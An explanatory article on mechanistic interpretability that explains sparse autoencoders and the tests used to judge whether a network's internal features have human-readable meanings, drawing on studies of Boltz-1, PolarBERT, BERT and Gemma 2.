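# Understanding AI internal features that predict well but have no human-readable meaning

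## What is an internal feature, and when does it lack a readable meaning?

An internal feature is a pattern in the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. Researchers treat each such pattern as one unit of what the network represents. Many features have a plain meaning. For example, a language model may have one that appears when the text is in Arabic and another that appears in the citations of scientific papers. Other features carry information about the input or about what the network will do next, but nobody has found words for what they represent.

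These features arise during training, and nobody designs them. Developers choose a training procedure, which sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out afterwards what goes on inside the network. Researchers have some reason to expect unfamiliar features. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do at all, so what such a network represents may not match any concept biologists have a word for.

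### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

For each input (in a language model, each token, meaning a word or a piece of a word), each layer of a network computes a list of numbers called the activation. Each position in that list is a neuron. Most neurons don't stand for one thing, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the activation has positions by giving each feature a direction (a fixed mixture of positions) instead of its own position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis and cites counterexamples to the idea that every feature is a single direction. Treating features as single directions is an approximation that works often enough to build tools on.

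The older of these tools is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property they have already labelled, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the classifier is linear, it yields a direction. Because researchers have to label the property first, probes are poorly suited to finding features that nobody has a concept for. A probe's success also shows only that the activations contain the information. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers can train a successful probe on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

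A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without the labels; *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats it as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, a candidate feature. Write h for the activation. The encoder computes z, the list of how active each latent is, and the decoder adds the latents' directions back up into ĥ, an approximation of h:

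z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The function σ forces most entries to zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Column i of D is the direction that latent i contributes. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of text:

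‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the latents' values, where λ is a number the researcher picks. This second term penalizes activity, so only a few latents are active at a time.

Take an invented activation of three numbers, h = (3, 4, 2), and a dictionary of four latents, with both offsets at zero:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Weighted sum for (3, 4, 2) | After ReLU | Decoder direction |
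|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

Latents 3 and 4 are active, and the decoder returns 2 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 2), which matches the original activation exactly. Real SAEs leave an error, sometimes a large one. According to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, when GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

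The same activation also equals 3 × latent 1 + 4 × latent 2 + 2 × latent 3. This sum is just as correct, but training penalizes it more because its values total 9 rather than 7. Training favors the two-latent version because of this penalty rather than anything in the activation itself, which matters when a latent turns out to be strange.

Researchers also use the dictionary to intervene. To test whether a latent contributes on a particular input, they remove it by setting it to zero, then run the rest of the network from the altered activation. Removing latent 4, for example, changes (3, 4, 2) to (0, 0, 2). As Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, any later change is due to that latent's contribution because everything else stays fixed. Researchers can also steer the network by adding to a latent. Adding ten units of latent 1 changes (3, 4, 2) to (13,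 4, 2). This tests how the network responds when they force the latent's direction up, possibly to values that it never reaches on ordinary text.

### Predictive, causal, readable

Interpretability researchers disagree about what a feature is, and much of the disagreement is about whether a feature must be readable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define features as interpretable properties that neurons encode, which makes an unreadable feature a contradiction in terms. Elhage et al. (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, don't require readability and count something as a feature if a large enough network would give it its own neuron. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. They allow concepts that have no natural description in human terms, although shortly before the definition they tie features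 to concepts that people can interpret. For Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, any single number in a representation is a feature, while a concept must have a description in natural language. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) finds a similar tension in the work of the AI company Anthropic, which distinguishes extracted features from human concepts but then relies on the two matching.

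A clean approach is to define a feature loosely, as a direction or pattern that researchers treat as one unit, and to ask separately whether it is predictive, causal, or readable. A feature is predictive if its activity carries information about some property or outcome. It is causal if removing or altering it changes what the network computes next. It is readable if a description in words people already understand predicts when it is active.

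Suppose a network reads hospital discharge notes and estimates the chance that a patient will return within thirty days. One of its latents is only predictive. It is active for 30% of the patients who return and 5% of those who don't, but no description fits the notes that activate it, and removing it doesn't change the estimate because no later layer uses it. A second latent is only causal. It is active on notes with nothing visible in common, equally often for patients who return and patients who don't, but removing it lowers the network's estimate from 40% to 30%. A third is only readable. It is active exactly when the note dates from a Tuesday, but Tuesday patients return no more often than others, and removing the latent doesn't change the estimate.

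Any readable feature predicts whatever its description names. The Tuesday latent, for example, predicts Tuesdays. Calling a feature "predictive" is therefore informative only if we specify what it should predict. In the hospital case, that is the patient's return.

People often assume that a feature with one property also has another, most often that an active feature influences the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) objects that the usual way of analysing SAEs relies on this assumption, which nobody has proved. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an example from Gemma 2, a language model from Google. One latent is active almost only on the word "primary", which makes it about as readable as latents get. Boosting it did almost nothing to make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous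 word had been "primary". So the latent does affect the output, but not in the way its label suggests.

### Five ways to lack a readable meaning

Calling a feature unreadable means that nobody has so far found a description in words that predicts when it is active. This can happen for quite different reasons.

People who read the hundred notes on which a latent is most active may see no pattern. One note might describe a hip replacement, another a case of pneumonia, and another a healthy birth. There may be no pattern, or there may be one in something the readers did not think to check, such as paragraph length.

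In a different case, people can recognize a pattern but cannot name it. Nurses who have studied fifty notes that activate a feature and fifty that don't might sort new notes correctly nine times in ten without being able to say what distinguishes them. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which one language model wrote explanations for another's neurons, raised the possibility that a neuron might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. Only the missing word is easy to fix, by coining one. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in another sense when they recommend SAEs for discovering "unknown" concepts. They mean concepts that the researcher could not have specified beforehand. These may be familiar, as when surprise turns out to predict clicks on a headline.

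Some features can be described in plain words, but the description is too long for anyone to hold in mind. A latent might be active on notes that mention a fall, except for patients under forty, unless they take blood thinners, and so on for three hundred clauses. OpenAI also mentions behaviour too complex to describe succinctly. One cause is a neuron that responds to many distinct concepts. Strictly speaking, such a feature is still readable. The longest possible description would be a list of every input that activated the latent, which wouldn't predict how it responds to new inputs. Readability is therefore a matter of degree, and the cut-off depends on what the description is for.

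A feature can also have a clear effect on the output but no clear trigger. An SAE latent reads from the activation through its encoder weights and writes to it through its decoder direction, and Liu and Deng stress that either side may make sense without the other. Arad and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 that, when boosted by the right amount, makes the model write fluent text about a girl whose hair is a mess. They scored its effect 0.81, because boosting it made hair-related tokens far more probable, and its input 0, because none of the tokens that most strongly activate it are among those it promotes. Someone who looked only at the activating text would not guess "hair". The latent would fully count as having no clear trigger only if its activating tokens also had nothing visible in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) collects similar earlier findings,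 in which interventions changed a model's behaviour in ways that the activating contexts did not predict.

Liu and Deng argue that a latent may change which earlier tokens the next layer draws on without lining up with any recognisable token on either side. They tested latents in Gemma 2 for whether the output tokens that each one promotes form a coherent cluster, and about a quarter passed. That fraction depends on cut-offs they set themselves, at the median values of one chosen layer, so it is not a count of readable latents. In a follow-up experiment, removing a latent that had passed shifted the raw score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a latent of matched size that had failed. The coherent clusters therefore correspond to real effects on the output. The experiment measured only token scores, so a latent that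 failed could still have effects elsewhere.

Finally, a latent may be hard to interpret because of the method used to find it. Barez and colleagues describe a failure called absorption. For example, a latent for words that start with S does not activate on "short" because another latent, specific to "short", already includes part of its direction. The S latent then seems to follow a simple rule with arbitrary exceptions, which come from the dictionary rather than the network. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together in the data, no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them, so one latent may cover both and have no sensible name. Also, when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the latents reappear, and rare ones vary the most. Sharkey and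 colleagues point out that people find plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions, so a readable label does not rule out any of these problems.

Reading the active cases may not be enough to tell an artefact from a concept that has no name, so researchers also need other kinds of evidence. Suppose they find that the hospital latent reappears whenever they retrain the SAE and that it picks out returning patients in new data, but still no one can say what it responds to. What is still missing if the latent predicts well?

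We may lose nothing when a feature has no description in words. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, which does not obviously require a word for every part. Yet the hospital cannot tell whether the latent responds to how ill the patients are or to the template that one ward uses for its notes. If it responds to the template, the prediction will fail as soon as the ward changes it. A description in words might expose the problem, but it might not. OpenAI cautions that even an explanation that scores well may record only a correlation and do very poorly on text unlike the text used to produce it.

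## How do researchers test whether a feature has a readable meaning?

Researchers can test whether a feature is readable by writing a description of it and measuring how well that description predicts when the feature is active. An SAE can have a million latents, too many to label by hand, so researchers usually use language models for both steps. One model reads text that activates the latent and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text.

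### Scoring a description

In OpenAI's 2023 method, called simulation, the second model predicts the latent's value for every token. Suppose the description is "words about falling" and the text is "She slipped on the stairs". The model might predict 0, 8, 0, 0, 2 for the five words, while the latent's real values are 0, 6, 0, 0, 0. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, which is 0.97 for this sentence.

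Simulation takes a lot of computing. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two scores that need less and are based on yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model uses the feature's description to pick out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, the researchers mark particular words and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. In one sample prompt, the description is about the tight end position in American football. Marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches are wrong. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that fuzzing is stricter than detection because the description has to fit the activating words and not just the passage around them.

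*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version of the detection test. The researchers showed GPT-4o-mini up to fifteen of the sequences that most activate a latent and asked for a short description. A separate copy of the model then used the description to classify 100 sequences, 50 that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that don't. Guessing would score 0.50 on average, while latents from a normally trained SAE averaged 0.90.

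A description can score well on random text without being precise. If a latent is active only on notes about hip fractures, the description "medical writing" would score almost as well as "hip fractures", because few random web pages are medical. A low score is also ambiguous, because the latent may have no pattern or the model may have described a clear pattern poorly.

### Testing without a description

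Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove that ambiguity by leaving the description out. Their intruder test presents five short passages, four that activate the latent to a similar degree and one intruder that doesn't activate it at all. The judge, a person or a language model, has to find the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges for 56 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the tenth that activated the latent most strongly. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the latents in much the same order (a correlation of 0.85) but were mostly lower than the humans' scores.

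They also reject the assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that fits into a few words. They require only that a person can grasp the pattern intuitively and tell active examples from inactive ones. This standard is looser than readability, and coherence is a better name for it. The nurses who can sort discharge notes but cannot say how they do it would give their latent a high intruder score. A latent that passes the intruder test when every attempted description fails is therefore a good candidate for a concept that people can recognize but have no word for.

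Detection and the intruder test do little to check whether a latent is inactive on text where it should be active. Suppose a latent is active only on mentions of watermelons, but on just one in five of them. All its active examples are about watermelons and almost none of the random text is, so the explanation "watermelons" gets a near-perfect detection score even though the latent misses 80% of the mentions.

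Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give a language model fifteen passages that activate a latent and have it write ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it. They don't tell the model the latent's label, because a vague label could make a reliable latent look unreliable.

They applied the test to an SAE with a million latents trained on Gemma 2. Of 1,347 latents whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. With only ten passages per latent, one that responds to 70% of such passages would activate on five or fewer about 15% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82, but it is very unlikely to explain the 23. Bad writing by the language model does not seem to be the cause either. Human raters, who did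 not know where each passage came from, judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

Roughly 6% of well-labelled latents fail to activate on at least half of what their label covers. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had dropped about four-fifths of the latents they sampled, and the ones they kept may be simpler. They dropped latents that activated too rarely or that stopped activating when the researchers shortened the surrounding text. They also found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger.

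A more demanding test is to replace a latent's real values with the values a language model predicts from its description. If the description captured the latent fully, the network would behave almost as before. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

### The Boltz-1 study

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) ask whether each latent is coherent, whether anyone can describe it, and whether the description predicts anything. Other researchers often combine these three questions. Boltz-1 is an open-source model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Protein models are useful for studying labelling because biologists have annotated the functions of many residues, the individual amino acids in a protein chain, and researchers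 can check labels against these annotations.

The researchers sampled 150 latents that are active fairly rarely from a dictionary of 2,048, and kept the 141 that passed a screen for how densely they were active. They ran the intruder test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In each trial, the judge saw five 33-residue stretches of protein with certain residues highlighted, along with the protein's name and any nearby annotations. A latent passed if the judge found the intruder in at least half of its trials, and 17 of the 141 passed.

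Next they checked what the judge relied on. They wrote a simple rule that picks the odd one out based only on which amino acids are highlighted. Over all 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3% of the time and the judge 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with the judge also passed with the rule. In 150 trials, the rule was useless because the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other four stretches. The judge scored 15.3% on those trials, no better than guessing.

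"Active on cysteine" is a readable meaning, so the 17 passes are real. But the test gave no evidence that the judge could recognize anything subtler, such as a residue's role in the protein. Of 111 latents whose activity was spread over several amino acids, only one passed, probably in part because the judge was prompted to start from the amino acid's identity.

For the third question, the researchers had a language model describe each latent separately and turned the descriptions into predictions. All 17 descriptions named the right kind of amino acid, which is unsurprising because the model had seen the highlighted residues. Sixteen also named a testable context, such as "histidine in the HRD motif", a short sequence found in enzymes called kinases. To test a context, the researchers compared the residues that activate the latent with other residues of the same kind. About half of the histidines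 that activate the HRD latent are in that motif, compared with about one in 215 histidines overall, so the motif is 114 times as common among them. Comparing with all residues would have given 4,516, because it would have credited the latent again for picking out histidine.

The context held up in 11 of the 16 cases, meaning that the whole 95% interval for the ratio lay above 1. A selection of the results:

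| What the description names | Times more common than for the same amino acids elsewhere (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif | 114 (68–178) | Holds |
| Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc | 13.0 (9.2–18.1) | Holds |
| Glycine in loops | 1.13 (1.07–1.19) | Holds, barely |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | Fails |
| Tyrosine at the edge of a disordered region | 1.29 (0.27–2.76) | Fails, on four residues |
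| Zinc binding (latent 329, which failed the intruder test) | 6.2 (2.8–11.4) | Holds |

The proline latent is active on 86.5% of all prolines in the data. The right label is just "proline", and the language model wrongly added a context. Two of the five failures are based on only four and seven residues, too few to test the description.

Latent 329 is an example of the opposite mistake. The judge found its intruder 42% of the time, below the passing threshold, but the latent identifies zinc-binding sites much better than chance. Jedryszek and Crook report it because it belongs with three other zinc latents that passed. They did not publish the same check for the other 123 latents that failed, so nobody knows how many of those also have an accurate description.

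The model that wrote the descriptions was given some of the annotations later used to check them. Removing the proteins it had been shown changed no result, although a stricter exclusion left two latents with too little data to test and moved a third below the threshold. The study covers one layer of one model, with one judge and no human raters. The researchers chose the range of activation frequencies after an earlier sample showed no link between how readable a latent is and whether it reappears in a retrained dictionary.

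### Labels that score well and mislead

One reason bad labels can pass these tests is the choice of test data. Ten of the 17 Boltz-1 latents are active on only a small share of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook calculated how a bare label like "glutamine" would score for such latents in simulation. The median correlation was 0.08 on random stretches of protein. It rose to 0.47, with equally incomplete labels, when half of the test stretches were the ones that activate the latent most.

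This problem is older than SAEs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. In a set of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were all questions about what a song meant. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, most described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Someone using only the Quora data would have labelled the neuron "meanings of songs" with some confidence. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

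The researchers also tested random directions, which nobody would expect to mean anything. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. The researchers explain this partly by geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be near each other and share a topic. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so those sentences and their topic change with the collection.

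In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation accurate if it fits the data people had when they came up with it, and fruitful if it also fits data they didn't have. The song label was accurate on Quora but not at all fruitful. A detection score computed on more text from the same source does little to distinguish a fruitful explanation from one that is only accurate.

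A label can also be correct without showing what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, which cannot do anything useful with language. In many settings, especially in the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well in fuzzing as labels for the trained models. Scores were close to chance in a control in which the researchers fed the trained model new random numbers for a token each time it appeared.

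That control suggests that the readable latents come from the input words themselves. Even in a random network, the word "small" enters as the same list of numbers each time, so an SAE can find a latent that is active on that word. Such a latent is easy to label, and the label predicts its activity well. One latent in a randomized model got a label about adjectives describing size, though in all three of its published top examples it activates only on "small".

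Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in the random copies. When a latent in a random copy did respond to many tokens, its label usually scored badly. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had a good label. This measurement suggests that SAEs find something real in trained models that the average label score cannot show, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

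Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. Their most successful version kept each latent's direction close to a random starting point and still scored 0.88, against 0.90 for normal training. However, the directions could still be partly learned. They only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and this allows a learned component as large as 0.6. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder at random, training could adjust little more than the threshold at which each latent becomes active, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. These results suggest that training matters, but that a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts.

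### What a failed test allows one to say

A latent may fail because of a problem with the judge. In an early version of Jedryszek and Crook's test, every latent scored close to chance. To check this result, they tried twenty latents that they already knew to track single amino acids, and the judge scored 17% on those too. They had limited its answers to 16 tokens, too few for it to reason before choosing. With 512 tokens, it scored 97% on the same latents. Less capable models also fail where people succeed. On Paulo and Belrose's latents, humans averaged 65%, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 27%.

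The result also depends on which examples the judge sees. Passages that activate a latent weakly are harder to interpret than those that activate it strongly. Some latents depend on words much earlier in the text and stop activating when researchers shorten the passage, so the judge may never see those words.

The result also depends on the vocabulary of the model that writes the description. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the example passages, the new text became less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general. *Semantic Regexes* is an attempt to fix this by having the model write labels in a structured language instead of free prose. Checking a label also requires annotations for whatever the label mentions. Several of the Boltz-1 descriptions mentioned protein features, such as the part that crosses a cell membrane, for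 which the researchers had no annotations, so they left those parts of the descriptions unscored. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices like these in the testing pipeline.

Researchers also choose the pass mark. Of the 141 Boltz-1 latents, 61 did better than chance by an ordinary statistical test, where luck alone would produce about seven. Of those 61, 44 still failed to reach the pass mark, but it would be wrong to call them all meaningless, because the judge could tell something about them. A few of the 44 may have beaten chance because of a small flaw in the intruder test, which sometimes made it possible to identify the intruder from the number of highlighted residues.

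A failed description test shows only that a particular model, given particular examples, did not write a description from which the same model could predict the latent's activity on a particular sample of text. A failed intruder test suggests only that a particular judge could not see what the examples had in common. Neither result supports the conclusion that the latent has no meaning, or even that it has no meaning people could read.

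Researchers can support a stronger conclusion by ruling out other explanations for a failed test. They can first check that latents with known meanings pass the same test, as Jedryszek and Crook eventually did. They can use examples from several sources and at several strengths, and choose intruders that share the examples' obvious property, so that the judge has to notice something else. They can also ask people who know the subject. If a latent still fails, they can fairly say that a competent search found no readable meaning. The dictionary may still be the problem, because a latent that matches none of the network's own features may have no meaning to find. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, and in their more realistic setting, three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of those directions.

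None of these tests changes anything inside the network, so the network may still depend on a latent that fails all of them.

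## Do models rely on features that match no known concept?

At least one model relies on a feature that matches none of the concepts researchers have tried. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) removed features from PolarBERT, a network that analyses data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. Removing a feature that had failed their tests for meaning made PolarBERT's estimates much worse, while removing one whose meaning they had carefully confirmed hardly changed them.

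### The PolarBERT study

When a neutrino hits something in the ice, it can produce a faint flash of light, which IceCube's sensors record as a series of pulses. PolarBERT takes in up to 127 pulses per event. Each pulse comes with its time, charge (a measure of brightness), sensor, and a flag that marks "auxiliary" pulses, which are more likely to be noise. PolarBERT condenses the event into a summary of 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head then uses this summary to estimate the direction the neutrino came from. The head has no other input, so it cannot bypass a change to the summary.

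This is a good test case because the events are simulated, so the researchers know each neutrino's true direction and can calculate the angular error, the angle between the true and estimated directions. They can also measure most candidate concepts directly instead of relying on a judge's impression of a few examples. Whether an event is bright, for example, depends on its total charge. The Boltz-1 researchers had a similar advantage in their protein annotations but did not alter anything inside the network.

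Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the summaries. Replacing a summary with the SAE's reconstruction moved the estimated direction by 0.65° on average. Replacing it with the average summary, which removes everything specific to the event, moved the estimate by 56.4°. The SAE therefore keeps nearly everything the direction head uses.

They tested latents in three steps and used different events for discovery, confirmation and intervention:

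1. **Association.** They measured how well a latent's activity separates events that have a property from events that don't. The score is the chance that a random event with the property activates the latent more strongly than a random event without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
2. **Matched controls.** Events with few auxiliary pulses also tend to be bright, so a latent that seems to track clean events might really track bright ones. The researchers therefore compared events that were alike in five other respects, such as total charge and number of pulses, and kept the latent only if it still separated them.
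3. **Intervention.** They set the latent to zero, or gave it values from a different kind of event, and measured the change in the output. They did the same to twenty control latents that are active about as often. To count as causal for the direction head, a latent had to raise the error by at least 0.05° and clearly exceed the controls.

Most latents matched none of the concepts. The best match was a "bright-clean" latent, active on bright events with few auxiliary pulses. It scored 0.91 on new events and 0.79 after matching, but removing it raised the angular error by only 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls.

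The information could be spread over many latents, in which case removing one would do little. The researchers therefore removed all 194 latents whose activity falls as the share of auxiliary pulses rises, and the error changed by −0.02°. Writing the values of clean events into noisy ones had no effect either. They repeated the tests with three more dictionaries, trained from different random starts. Removing the bright-clean latent never mattered, and removing the larger group mattered in only one, where the group happened to include a latent of a quite different kind.

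This other kind of latent is dense, meaning active on a large share of inputs (here about 41% of events). Its average activity rises with brightness, but it separates individual bright events from dim ones with a score of only 0.53, barely better than guessing, so it failed the concept tests. Removing it raised the angular error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim clean ones. Turning it up also raised the error, which was lowest when the researchers left the latent unchanged. They conclude that the latent helps keep the summary usable and that the head does not read brightness from it. The other three dictionaries contained similar latents.

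The ordinary SAE might have divided the summary in a way that doesn't suit the direction head, so the researchers trained four more dictionaries to preserve the head's output. Each had between 6 and 16 latents whose removal changed the estimate more than the controls did. None of these latents passed the tests for any concept on the researchers' list, which covered event quality, auxiliary activity, charge, both angles of the neutrino's direction, depth, shape, and angular error. Two of the dictionaries contained a good bright-clean latent, but it was not one of the causal latents.

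### One axis with 98% of the sensitivity

The researchers also measured the direction head's sensitivity without using a dictionary. For each event, they calculated how much the estimate would change if they nudged the summary in any direction. Over many events, 98% of the total sensitivity lay along a single axis. A separate set of events gave an axis only 5.6° away, whereas two random directions would be about 90° apart. The axis is nearly perpendicular to every validated latent, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.15. It is much closer to the causal latents from a dictionary trained to preserve the output, with a similarity of about 0.8.

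The 98% figure for PolarBERT's axis reflects a minority of events for which the head is very sensitive. The axis's share of a single event's sensitivity has a median of 0% and a mean of 14.9%. For example, if nine events each have a sensitivity of 0.2, all in other directions, and a tenth has a sensitivity of 100, all along the axis, then the axis accounts for 100 out of 101.8, or 98% of the total, even though its share is zero for nine of the ten events.

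The axis may have a human-readable meaning that nobody has found yet. The researchers compared it with linear probes for five quantities: angular error, two measures of auxiliary activity, total charge, and zenith (the vertical angle of the neutrino's path). They did not compare it with a probe for the horizontal angle, although the head has to estimate that angle too. They did test the causal latents against both angles, but only as part of a fixed list of concepts, and they do not report an open-ended search for descriptions. A physicist who studied the events that activate those latents might recognize something that was not on the list.

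Other results from the same study show that searching the final layer one latent at a time can miss concepts that PolarBERT represents. No latent in that layer tracks how deep in the detector an event took place, but one in the second layer does so almost perfectly, with a score of 0.986. No single latent in the final layer tracks the shape of an event either, though linear probes can recover several measures of shape from the summary. Depending on the measure, it takes between 32 and 256 latents to match 90% of what the whole dictionary provides.

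### The same latents matter to a different output

Direction estimates have no obvious need for information about whether an event is clean. An estimate of how wrong they are likely to be does. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second small network, the uncertainty head, to predict the angular error from the same summaries, and they left the rest of PolarBERT unchanged. The named latents now mattered:

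| What they removed | Change in angular error of the direction head | Change in error predicted by the uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent | +0.03° | × 1.36 |
| 194 latents linked to clean events | −0.02° | × 2.18 |
| 135 latents linked to auxiliary pulses | −0.01° | × 0.92 |

The factors apply to one plus the predicted error in degrees. The signs make sense, because an event should look less reliable without the evidence that it is clean. The effect of the bright-clean latent appeared in all four dictionaries. The uncertainty head also works well, since the 20% of events it rates most reliable have a median angular error of about 3.2°, compared with 20.2° for the brightest 20% and 51.3° for all events.

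A latent is therefore causal only with respect to a particular output. PolarBERT's direction head, as far as the tests show, depends on unnamed features and not on named ones, while its uncertainty head depends heavily on features that physicists can name.

### When removing a latent misleads

The large effect of PolarBERT's dense latent could partly be an artifact of the dictionary. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) identify a way this can happen in language models. A few dimensions of a model's activations can take enormous values on certain tokens, so between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers they studied lies along one direction.

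An SAE can rebuild this direction with a single latent that points the same way, or with several that point partly sideways and whose sideways parts cancel out. For example, it can produce (10, 0) by adding 6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) and 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6). Removing the second latent leaves (5, 3.75). The 3.75 was not in the original activation and appears only because the second latent no longer cancels it. The model's predictions may get much worse even though the model never used the removed latent's direction as a separate feature.

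Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much damage their removal caused, then looked for the same latents in SAEs trained from other random starts. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents did not reappear, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen ones. In four models, removing only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution caused 88–100% of the damage. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, most of the top 50 did reappear. So some latents with large effects do survive retraining, but a standard ranking can place artefacts above them.

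PolarBERT's dense latent could be part of a similar balance. Turning such a latent up or down would upset the balance, which fits the pattern that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues observed. They put the summary's 256 numbers on a common scale before training, which makes it less likely that a few huge values dominate. They also found a latent with the same role in every dictionary, but this doesn't rule out such a balance, because they matched the latents by behaviour and every dictionary that Delisle and Tan examined also had some cancelling latents. The evidence from the sensitivity axis is less open to this explanation because it comes from the direction head itself. Moving the summary along the head's most sensitive directions also changed the estimate.

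Removal can also make a feature look less important than it is. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to one word and its variants, which are among the most readable. Removing such a latent made the model less likely to produce its word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across several models and SAEs. In one family of SAEs, however, the word returned to near its original rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time, apparently because other parts of the network made up for the loss. The effects were also often small. Removing a latent for a content noun changed the noun's score by more than 0.1 in only 13% of cases, compared with 58% for numbers and digits.

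Language models also rely on features that people can interpret, but how interpretable a feature is is a poor guide to how much it matters. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the features it could interpret explained only a third of the variation in a language model's activations. Among those features, the ones that responded most selectively to a concept did not have the largest effects.

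### Dense latents in language models

Some latents in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens, and the text that activates them usually shows no clear pattern. Researchers long suspected that these dense latents were a by-product of training, and some have added penalties to SAE training to get rid of them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether the training procedure produces dense latents by itself. They took an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma 2, erased all the directions its dense latents cover from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training alone produced dense latents, they should have come back, but almost none did. When the researchers instead erased the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had dense latents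 as before, so something in the activations must give rise to them. Cancelling latents are also less of a worry here, because Delisle and Tan found that around 90% of the most damaging latents in the Gemma 2 models reappeared after retraining.

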